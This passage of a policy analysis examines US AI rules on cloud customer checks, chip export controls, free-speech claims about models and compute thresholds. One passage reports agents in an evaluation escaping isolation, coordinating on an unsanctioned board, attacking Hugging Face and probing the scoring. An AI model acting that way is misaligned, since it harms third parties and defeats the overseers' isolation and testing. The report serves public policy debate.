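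Allison and Triolo propose an international system in which developers report their own training runs to their governments, which then share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had given notice. Most of the conflict would disappear, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers disclose about customers, not what customers disclose about themselves. A hostile developer might not report, but the cloud company could then refuse to rent to it.

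The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) and ten other trade groups also raised the SCA, in a joint letter sent on the same day as CDT's comment. They asked the government to clarify "if and how" the rule interacted with the statute, a milder request than CDT's, which was to drop the reports. They also objected that cloud companies don't readily have information about how their customers train or protect models, a practical point that CDT did not make.

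They argued mainly that identity checks would not work, because hackers who rent servers to attack someone are unlikely to give their real names. They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security that had reached the same conclusion. They preferred "abuse deterrence" programs, which could already earn a provider an exemption from the checks under the proposed rule. Under such a program, a provider looks for suspicious behavior on its accounts and may suspend a customer or notify the police. This probably catches more hackers than a form asking for their names, but it replaces identity records with continuous monitoring of customers' activity, which a privacy group might consider worse. CDT's comment does not discuss the exemption, so although CDT and the industry agree on the SCA, they may not agree on this alternative.

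### Which models, and whose passports?

CDT also argued that section 7.308 could apply to nearly every large model. Models that help programmers write code can already help people find and exploit software flaws. The rule's list of malicious uses also included misinformation and "social engineering" (tricking people into revealing passwords or other secrets). Any model that writes fluent text can help with that. CDT could not tell which large models would lack "potential capabilities" that "could" be used for these purposes.

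The wording is as broad as CDT feared, but the definition also required a model to meet technical conditions that the department would publish later. CDT's comment does not mention that Biden's order had set an interim test for this same category, more than 10^26 operations on a computing cluster above a certain size. Under that test, section 7.308 would have covered very few training runs in 2024. CDT was still right that the proposal itself contained no numerical threshold. The department could have chosen a much lower one, and the vague language about capabilities would have done little to prevent that.

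The passport argument also doesn't account for the rule's definition of a U.S. person, which includes "any person located in the United States". CDT wrote that customers would need a passport, a green card or possibly a birth certificate to prove that they are U.S. persons, because foreign visitors can also get American driver's licenses. Providers would then keep copies, including those of journalists and dissidents, to show auditors. But under the rule's definition, someone renting a server from Ohio would have to prove only that she was in Ohio, whatever her nationality.

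CDT's concern is more justified for Americans abroad, who would have to prove citizenship or permanent residence. It is also somewhat justified for those at home, since customers can disguise their location online and the rule required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be a U.S. person. A cautious provider might ask everyone for a passport as the simplest proof. CDT wanted the department to specify which evidence was acceptable and to require providers to destroy the documents promptly after checking them. Neither change would have hindered the government much, because exempt customers' documents served no further purpose under the rule.

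CDT's strongest objection to the rule for foreign customers is to the records providers would have to keep. Cloud companies already collect names and payment details, as Allison and Triolo point out, but a list of every access shows roughly where a person was and when. Providers would have to keep these records for two years after an account closes or falls out of use, so if a customer keeps an account for five years, the record of the first day would be held for at least seven. CDT called this disproportionate because it applied to all foreign customers, however small the risk they posed, and warned that the records would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop. The rule did require encryption or similar protection and limited which employees could see the files, which reduces the risk of theft but doesn't remove it.

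CDT added that long retention conflicts with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which often requires companies to delete data they are not using. It asked for "a more limited data set for a more limited period of time", but did not say which items to drop or how long would be acceptable, so it is hard to judge whether investigators could have worked with CDT's version. Hackers often stay undetected for months, so if providers deleted the records within weeks, many investigations would find nothing.

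### One researcher under both versions

Suppose a researcher in Nairobi rents eight Nvidia H100 chips for ten days to adapt an open model to Swahili medical texts. At the speed and price assumed earlier for these chips, the job takes about 2.8 × 10^21 operations and costs about $3,800. The 10^26 threshold is roughly 36,000 times larger. A year later her employer, a Kenyan company, rents a large cluster from the same provider for a training run above that threshold. The table covers the case where the department keeps 10^26 as its test and the provider offers its services to the public.

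| | Proposed rule | With CDT's changes |
|---|---|---|
| She opens an account | Provider verifies her identity and collects her address, payment and contact details | Provider still verifies her identity but keeps fewer details |
| She uses the chips | Provider records the internet address and time of each access | CDT asks for less data but doesn't say whether these records would go |
| She closes the account | Provider keeps everything for at least two more years | Provider keeps less, for a shorter period |
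| Report on her ten-day job | None | None |
| Report on her employer's training run | Within 15 days, with the company's details, its owners, its payment and access records, and the size and dates of the run | None, unless officials obtain a subpoena, court order or warrant |

CDT's legal argument changes only the last row, which concerns a company spending well over $100 million. The earlier rows affect the researcher, and for those CDT conceded that the rule was lawful and asked only for moderation. If she moved to Boston on a visa, she would become a U.S. person under the rule and the provider would no longer need to keep a file on her.

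### Would a size limit meet the objection?

Supporters want customer checks partly because companies can use cloud computing to get around export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data center elsewhere. Allison and Triolo explain that the proposed rule would have let the government see who was training the most advanced models and where. They also report that officials could answer critics by saying the rules would at first apply only to "a handful of foreign companies". That was probably true of the training reports, but not of the identity checks, which covered every foreign customer.

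Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a more selective scheme in a 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted a compute threshold that the government would adjust over time so that the checks would cover only frontier developers. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report those that posed a high risk. They argued that rented computing can be controlled more precisely than chips, since a provider can limit a customer's use and cut off access at any time. ChinaTalk's *Can BIS Control the Cloud* makes a similar case. The Commerce Department banned high-end chip sales to all of China because it could not tell who was using the chips there, whereas a cloud company can distinguish between its customers.

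A high threshold would meet most of the privacy objection. Providers can already see which customers use large amounts of computing power, so they would need to identify only those customers. Nearly all of them would be companies, and a company has less to fear than a dissident from a record of its address and owners. The threshold could be as low as 10^25 operations, since a run of that size still costs far more than an individual can pay. A lower threshold would also cover more of the leading models, since Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

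The SCA objection would remain, because the statute protects large customers as well as small ones. Congress could remove that objection with a narrow exception for training runs above the threshold. Evading the checks by splitting a training run between providers is difficult, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, though a customer might still hide behind several accounts at one provider.

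But a size limit would defeat the original purpose of the 2021 order. A hacker needs only a few cheap servers to attack a network, so any threshold high enough to protect the Nairobi researcher would also exempt the hacker. The department had combined hacking and AI training in one rule, and the privacy harm came mostly from the older part, on hacking. The trade groups asked the department to split the rule and consider the training reports separately, which would have helped CDT's case as well. They also wanted those reports limited to "countries of concern". That limit is less attractive for privacy, since a provider must still find out where its customers come from, and the people still reported would include dissidents in those countries.

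Foreign governments had their own concerns. Allison and Triolo describe a report in which French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". CDT also warned that foreign customers might leave for other providers, some of them less secure. If they did, the United States would no longer be able to monitor the customers it most wanted to watch.

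### The rule on remote access to chips

On November 19, 2026, BIS put into effect a rule that pursues the second of these aims by another route. BIS (2026) described its purpose as stopping companies from getting around chip controls through data centers in third countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the rule controls the chips because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export. A company needs an export license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

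The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would need about a year for 10^25 operations and ten years for 10^26. The rule therefore applies well below the scale of frontier training but far above anything an individual researcher would rent. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that already provide this much computing to such companies have 90 days to obtain a license.

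Only part of CDT's 2024 argument fits this rule. The rule applies to companies, so it doesn't cover a Chinese student renting a server in Berlin, and the law firms' summaries mention no two-year archive or automatic report on each customer. But a data center operator still has to know where its customers and their parent companies are based. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests that the threshold counts those customers together. If it does, an operator may need to check small companies too, because several of them could together exceed the threshold.

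Other chip rules come closer to the disclosures CDT opposed. BIS's 2026 conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China and Macau require the exporter to describe the buyer's know-your-customer procedures. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports that exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and several other countries. The government gets these names without a subpoena, but it gets them from a company applying for permission to sell, and the SCA may not cover the data center.

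Congress may go further. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that the bill, which was in a Senate committee in March, leaves the details to later regulations. Its definition covers access by any "foreign person", including individuals, even if the access is merely negligent. The firm suggests that cloud companies consider screening customers by location and internet address and logging their activity more closely. Companies that fear penalties could therefore keep many of the records in the 2024 proposal, with no rule limiting how long they keep them or who may see them.

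The Senate version would also cover the training of models capable of surveillance that undermines human rights, which digital-rights groups might welcome. The same bill could therefore restrict one kind of surveillance while encouraging another.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location, so that exporters could detect smuggling. A chip's location in a data center reveals little about the people who rent it remotely. The privacy risk would grow if legislators extended the requirement to chips in personal computers, or if the same mechanism began to report what a chip was doing.

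The public can comment on the November rule until January 19, 2027. A group applying CDT's earlier reasoning could ask BIS to state that small customers don't count toward the threshold, and to limit what license applications reveal about larger ones.

### The comparison with age checks

EFF's opposition to online age verification is one way to test whether its views on identity checks are consistent. Many American states require pornography sites, and sometimes social media companies, to confirm that visitors are old enough. EFF argues that such laws shut out people without suitable documents, expose adults' identity documents to theft, and make adults give up their anonymity to see lawful material. It filed a brief against one such law in Texas, which the Supreme Court upheld in June 2025 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

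The federal proposal of 2024 resembles these laws because a cloud company would have to check its American customers to find the foreign ones, just as a website has to check adults to find minors. Someone who rents a cheap server to publish an anonymous blog has much the same interest in privacy as someone who reads one. EFF's reasons for opposing age checks would also count against the proposed rule's identity checks, even if officials needed a warrant to see the records.

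In its letter on SB 1047, EFF objected more narrowly that the limits on officials' access to the records were unclear. The bill would have required identification only from very large customers, so this narrower objection is consistent with EFF's position on age checks if the number of people affected matters. But EFF did not give that reason, and it did not say in the letter whether it would accept the identity checks if officials had to get a warrant.

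EFF and CDT may also disagree about whether deleting identity records is enough. EFF opposed the Texas law even though it barred websites and their contractors from keeping identifying information. By that standard, CDT's request that cloud companies promptly destroy passport copies would not be enough to protect the anonymous blogger. Few of EFF's reasons apply to a company buying a $140 million training run.

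## Is restricting access to a model a restriction on speech?

EFF argues that restricting access to a model can restrict speech. Its argument draws on 1990s lawsuits over encryption software, in which appeals courts accepted that computer code can be speech but held that it can still be regulated. In June 2026 EFF applied that history to the Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models. EFF has also backed Anthropic in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, but the speech claim that a court accepted there concerns punishment for public criticism and does not depend on whether AI models are speech.

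### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, American export rules required a license to put encryption software on the internet, because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish a paper about an encryption program he had written, along with its human-readable source code, and he sued with EFF's support. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him 2 to 1. Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003) explains that the court found the rules an invalid prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Judge Fletcher called them a "prepublication licensing scheme" and objected that they gave officials boundless discretion without adequate procedural safeguards.

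The decision was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests, because the judges stressed that not all software is expression, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Bright, who supplied the second vote, saw merit in the dissent's view that source code often isn't expressive, Internet Library notes. The Ninth Circuit later granted the government a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the trial judge. The case ended in 2003 without another appellate decision on the speech question, so the 1999 opinion binds no court.

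*Junger v. Daley* is better authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. He also worried that the export rules might stop him from admitting foreign students to his class, according to ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. The June 2026 directive similarly covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Officials told Junger that he could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but would need a license for the electronic version if it included covered software, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

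In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But it said courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The judges chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve an "important or substantial governmental interest". The Supreme Court also requires the government to show that the harm is real and that the rule would actually reduce it, without burdening much more speech than necessary.

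In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court applied the same kind of test and ruled against the publisher. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs, and film studios sued under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The court agreed that DeCSS was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law was aimed at what the program made a computer do, not at any idea it conveyed. Even if a developer proved that a model is speech, a court would still weigh the danger.

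### EFF's argument in June 2026

Six days after the directive, Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, set out EFF's objection. It has four parts:

1. Publishing software is protected expression. AI models raise new questions, but limiting access to them raises the same constitutional concerns as the old limits on encryption.
2. Activists, innovators and ordinary users need such tools to express themselves, so the government burdens their speech as well as the developer's when it takes the tools away.
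3. Export controls are unusually easy to abuse, especially when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.
4. The government imposed these controls on one company, which it had already tried to punish, while comparable models faced only a voluntary review.

EFF does not conclude that every restriction would be unconstitutional, and it concedes that the real cybersecurity risks of advanced AI "may ultimately justify limited regulations". It asks for rules that are rational, evenhanded and no more burdensome than necessary, which is close to what intermediate scrutiny already requires. This position is softer than the one EFF took in 2023, when it compared control of generative AI to control of printing presses. The article attributes the export controls to an executive order, but the Commerce Department issued them separately.

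EFF's argument about users partly conflicts with its argument about risk. EFF argues that the controls were unnecessary, suggesting that Mythos may be only a modest improvement that competitors are about to match. But if competing models are nearly as good, people who lose Mythos lose little of their ability to speak. EFF has a better example in an open letter from cybersecurity experts, who wrote that the controls kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. A small difference between models might matter when defenders are racing attackers.

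The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. Just Security also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. But the government could address the complaint by restricting every comparable model, which EFF would presumably oppose even more.

### The separate claim of retaliation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before the export directive. The company's terms let the military use its model Claude for most purposes but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses", and the company publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.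 Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

EFF joined a brief that the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) filed in June, as did the libertarian Cato Institute, the trade group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The groups argued that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment in two independent ways. It had tried to make Anthropic change Claude's design, which they considered expressive, and it had punished the company for its public statements. The retaliation claim depends on why the government acted, so a truck manufacturer that the Pentagon blacklisted for criticizing it could bring the same claim.

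On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the retaliation claim in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had given the company a top-secret clearance. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute became public. Officials had then attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and complained of its hostility in the press. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic based on its viewpoint or the content of its speech. EFF acknowledged in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that the ruling left open whether a company's choices about how others use its technology are themselves speech.

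Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2 to 1 to uphold the label under the other statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's "refusal to assent to a contract term", not its support for AI regulation. The dissenting judge thought the statute covered only deceptive and subversive acts, which would not include a supplier's open restrictions on use.

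In *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, legal scholar Calvert (2026) describes Anthropic as claiming that it was punished for publicly expressing its view and for sticking to it. Lin thought the government had punished the company for expressing the view, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was for sticking to it. The timing gives each some support. Hegseth made his threat conditional on the contract two days before Anthropic's public refusal, but newspapers had already been covering the dispute for weeks. If deciding what a model may do is speech, as EFF and its allies argue, then refusing the contract term might be protected too, and the D.C. Circuit's distinction would matter much less.

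On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

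Lin's ruling gives little support to EFF's argument about access to models. The ruling concerned the Pentagon's label, not the June directive, and EFF left open whether the directive was another punishment or "simply a misguided security measure".

### Weights, hosted services and training

The encryption cases fit published weights best, since other researchers learn from an open-weight model by studying and altering it. But the Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers communicate in it, and hardly anyone can read a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces. Their unreadability may not be decisive, since the court in *Corley* remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be speech. Unlike a novelist, who chooses every word, a developer chooses the data and the training method and cannot predict most of the resulting numbers.

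Mythos and Fable were hosted services, so Anthropic was not publishing any code that the directive could censor. EFF's case therefore has to rest on what the models produce and what users do with them. The brief compares Claude to a newspaper whose editors decide what to print, because Anthropic trains it on written principles and teaches it to refuse some requests. The comparison works reasonably well for refusals, which Anthropic chooses in advance, but less well for ordinary answers, which nobody at the company reads before customers see them. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the chatbot company rely on its users' right to receive information. That ruling helps EFF's argument about users more than its argument about code.

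The directive also targeted foreign nationals. The Supreme Court has held that foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights, so the government could have more easily defended an order that covered only them. Foreigners living in the country do have such rights, as do the Americans who lost access when Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

Training is furthest from publication, and EFF's article does not discuss it. A duty to report a large training run, or to protect the model from theft, leaves the developer free to decide what the model will express. By contrast, the brief cites the legal scholar Gilad Abiri's suggestion that a law prescribing a model's values could be compelled speech.

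A neutral rule on dangerous capabilities would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. If Congress barred the release of any model that can break into well-defended networks without human help, the rule would concern what the model does, as in *Corley*. A court would therefore probably apply intermediate scrutiny and ask for evidence of the danger. EFF's article leaves room for such a rule. A law requiring models to be "patriotic", the quality Hegseth found lacking in Anthropic's service, would regulate ideas and almost certainly fail.

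A license is harder to defend than a clearly defined ban, because officials decide case by case before anyone may publish. Judge Fletcher's objections in *Bernstein* suggest that a lawful license would need definite standards, short deadlines and prompt review by a court. The Romney bill of 2024 would have sent appeals to the Secretary of Commerce, not a judge. A secret test like the one in the current federal framework would be even harder to defend if review became mandatory.

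The government's best precedent may be *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that named one company and could cut about 170 million Americans off from a service they used to speak. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and unanimously upheld the law on national security grounds. A law that singles out a company can therefore survive if the government can explain what makes that company different, which in TikTok's case was Chinese control. The Commerce Department offered no comparable public explanation for Anthropic.

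EFF and its allies went further in their brief than EFF had in its article, arguing that strict scrutiny applies even where national security is at stake. They cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court applied a demanding test. But the government won that case because the justices deferred to its judgment about terrorism.

The brief's argument about design also applies beyond Anthropic's restrictions. If the government can't make a developer remove safeguards, on the grounds that they are expressive, another developer could argue that the government can't make it add any. That would threaten laws like SB 1047. EFF did not make this argument against SB 1047 in 2024, and its later concession about "limited regulations" suggests that it may not want to take the principle that far.

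### Was the danger "hardly a new feat"?

Under intermediate scrutiny, the strength of EFF's case depends partly on how dangerous these models are. EFF wrote that finding and exploiting existing software flaws was "hardly a new feat" for a language model. That was true in a narrow sense, as CDT had told the Commerce Department two years earlier, but a court would care more about how much harm a model can do than about when a model first did something similar. A model that helps an expert find one flaw is far less dangerous than a large group of models that can break into a company on their own.

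That is roughly what happened the next month, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

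After this incident, a government defending limits on such models could point to a real attack instead of relying on a developer's warnings. EFF's article now looks too dismissive of the risk. EFF couldn't have known about the attack in June, but it could have by September 18, when its statement on Newsom's executive order contrasted present harms with "sci-fi scenarios". The agents, though not superintelligent, worked together against a real company in a way their developer had not authorized.

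The same incident supports EFF's complaint about unequal treatment, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, whose models were not under the export controls that Commerce had imposed on Anthropic. It also shows that the directive fitted the danger poorly, since the attack came from a developer's test and a ban on foreign users would not have prevented it. Helen Toner, interim executive director of CSET, warned in an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally, and that barriers to release would prolong the period when only the companies have access. Rules on how developers isolate and monitor their agents would address the July attack more directly, and they would raise few speech questions because they don't limit what anyone may publish or read.

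### Who shares EFF's view?

The Cato Institute comes closest, although its general opposition to regulation gives it other reasons to object. A June briefing paper by the Cato Institute (2024) described AI as a cheap communication tool that politicians and activists can use to translate their messages and reach new audiences. That supports EFF's point that users need such tools. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026), Cato warned in May that government approval before release could become a "kill switch" over speech.

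After the directive, Cato put more weight on the risk of political retaliation. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argued that this risk is especially high for a product that can create expressive content. His argument doesn't depend on a court deciding that a model is speech. It assumes only that officials might want to control what people make with it. He called the current arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and said it was in some ways worse than formal licensing, because a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration must at least decide on technical grounds and allow appeals.

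Londoño also concluded that companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but the Anthropic episode is poor evidence for that. He reports the company's account that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. If so, cooperating did not protect Anthropic, and the problem was unpredictability more than a penalty for skipping the tests. Like EFF, he accepts that some rules may be necessary. He wants Congress to write clear standards that apply only to significant risks.

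In March 2026, CDT and the ACLU filed their own joint brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026) focused on why Anthropic's advocacy for limits on domestic surveillance with AI matters, and on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect. The two groups were therefore defending what the company said about its model, and their stated purpose did not include showing that the model itself is speech. They filed three months before the export directive, so the brief is not evidence of their views on the directive.

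The ACLU welcomed the *Junger* ruling in 2000, and its Ohio legal director called the decision "a great day for programmers" in the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*. This shows that the ACLU supported protecting source code that people write and read, but a search found no ACLU statement extending the principle to AI models.

In June 2026, Access Now joined Tech Justice Law, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups in a brief supporting neither party. According to Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026), they argued that both the administration and the technology companies have obligations to protect civilian life. A group that holds this view might welcome Anthropic's refusal to allow autonomous weapons and still object to leaving the decision to Anthropic. EFF, which has a similar worry about surveillance, applauded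 Lin's ruling but complained that Congress had left people's privacy to negotiations between the military and an AI company.

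## Would these rules entrench the largest companies?

Most frontier-model laws would probably do little to entrench the largest companies, because they exempt small developers and complying with them costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The entrenchment objection is stronger against rules that apply to developers of every size, such as California's AB 412, a copyright-disclosure bill that EFF opposed in 2025 and 2026. It is also stronger against rules that hold publishers of open-weight models responsible for what other people do with them.

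The objection has four steps:

1. Complying with a rule has fixed costs. Somebody has to read the law, write the reports and answer the regulator, however few customers the company has.
2. Fixed costs weigh more on small developers. EFF argued against AB 412 that large companies will hire lawyers and compliance teams, while small developers usually can't.
3. Publishers of open-weight models carry an extra risk, because they can't monitor or stop later use as a closed provider can. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face made this argument about SB 1047.
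4. Small and open developers therefore leave the market or never enter it. EFF predicted this outcome for AB 412 too.

The best evidence for the last step comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent and data storage fell by 26 percent. Production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of them. Yet the burden fell on small firms, and the market became more concentrated, which benefited large ones. A rule can therefore cost little overall and still help incumbents. But the GDPR applies to businesses of almost every size. The review concludes that legislators should reserve the heaviest duties for the largest companies, which is roughly what SB 53 does.

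### The open-weight filings of March 2024

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. Mozilla and CDT organized a joint letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Twenty-three organizations and 24 academics signed it, including EFF, the Open Technology Institute, Data & Society and the trade association Chamber of Progress. Access Now and the ACLU are not on the list. Many signatories planned to file longer comments of their own, but the letter doesn't list which ones, so it doesn't show whether EFF did.

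The signatories agreed that open models bring significant benefits, including lower barriers for startups and easier outside scrutiny, and that policy should preserve those benefits. They also agreed that regulators should look for clear evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models or existing tools like Photoshop. Regulators, in their view, should address well-defined risks through tailored measures, such as enforcing civil-rights law, before considering broad restrictions like export controls on model weights.

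The incumbency objection appears only in a footnote, which warns that the licensing needed for export controls could "disproportionately harm small firms". This supports the second step of the argument, but the footnote gives no figures. Another footnote cites the *Junger* and *Bernstein* encryption cases, so CDT and Mozilla had endorsed a cautious form of the speech argument two years before EFF used it against the June 2026 directive. The signatories also asked for measures of risk "not solely based on" computing power. EFF signed that request one day before it wrote to California legislators about SB 1047, but its own letter did not challenge the compute threshold.

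In its announcement, Mozilla (2024) went further than the letter and accused closed AI companies of using fears of misuse to hide "a clear agenda to stifle competition". Such a motive is hard to prove, but a rule can shut out small firms whatever its supporters intended. CDT's Kevin Bankston, quoted in the same announcement, said that the benefits of open models were clear but their additional risks were not, and urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of these models.

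Two days after the joint letter, four groups filed *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024): the ACLU, the Center for American Progress, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which had also signed the letter. They welcomed openness mainly because it helps auditors and journalists find discrimination, but they opposed any automatic exemption for open models. They said an employer that screens applicants with an open model should have to audit it, with independent outsiders involved, just as it would a closed one. They wanted any duties on the model's original developer to fit the developer's role.

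The ACLU's coalition also doubted that openness would produce much competition by itself. Few companies can afford the infrastructure to run a large model, so most open models depend on a handful of cloud companies. Those companies sell their own closed models and have no duty to host other developers' models. Large developers may also open a model to benefit from outsiders' improvements and close it later.

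The Open Technology Institute signed the joint letter, but in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) also asked for a "common baseline of governance requirements" for every foundation model, open or closed. They argued that openness is a matter of degree, so a law that treated open and closed models differently would lead to endless disputes over which models were open. They thought the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, but acknowledged one measurable harm, the spread of child sexual abuse material made with open image models.

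All three filings favor openness but differ on safeguards. The joint letter acknowledges that openness may sometimes make risks worse but asks for no general safeguards. The ACLU's coalition would require audits mostly for consequential uses, such as hiring and housing, while the Open Technology Institute would set requirements for the models themselves.

Trivedi and Meysenburg believed that a common baseline would give new companies their best chance. The fixed-cost argument suggests the opposite, since identical duties cost a small developer a larger share of its income. Their proposal could still help new companies if the baseline were light and mostly required disclosure. If it required developers to monitor users, an open-weight publisher could not comply.

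### Who still bears a burden under the thresholds?

Legislators have mostly responded to this objection with size thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that legislators worried about barriers to competition can use a threshold based on development cost to limit regulation to expensive models. California's legislators included a minimum computing cost in SB 1047 and a $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53. New York has since adopted the same revenue threshold in its amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

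New York's and California's laws put little burden on companies that only deploy someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that New York excludes firms that merely use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 53 covers only companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model.

Some duties do apply to developers below the revenue line. SB 53 requires incident reports from any frontier developer, according to an analysis for the California Legislature, and New York requires transparency reports from all of them. But these developers must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which costs about $140 million at the chip prices assumed earlier, and a company that can raise that much can afford to write a report.

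Companies that modify models are harder to classify. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) warns that the EU's duties could reach firms that alter a covered model, perhaps even by building software around it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) considers a cutoff at 15 percent of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million, which only large organizations could afford. But at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, it would cost roughly $2 million, which many funded startups could afford.

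A secondary definition in an earlier version of New York's law could have undone its size test by covering any model that a developer had distilled from a larger one at a computing cost above $5 million. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) objected that this could cover well-funded startups far from the frontier. The amended definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, is simply a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

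The remaining burden is indirect. Startups build on open models because they are cheap, so a law that discourages a large company from releasing one also hurts small companies that the law doesn't cover. Opponents of SB 1047 made this argument in 2024, when Meta's Llama models had more than 300 million downloads, as Local News Matters reported. Ion Stoica, a cofounder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that open models from abroad would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Newsom vetoed the bill, so Stoica's prediction was never tested.

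The argument about indirect harm is reasonable for SB 1047, which held developers to a standard of care that covered other people's modifications. It is much weaker for SB 53, which requires open-weight publishers to describe their precautions and report incidents but not to guarantee how others will behave.

### What does compliance cost?

In September 2024, BIS proposed a federal reporting rule, separate from its rule on cloud customers. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters. BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that reporting would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, and certified that it would have no significant effect on small businesses.

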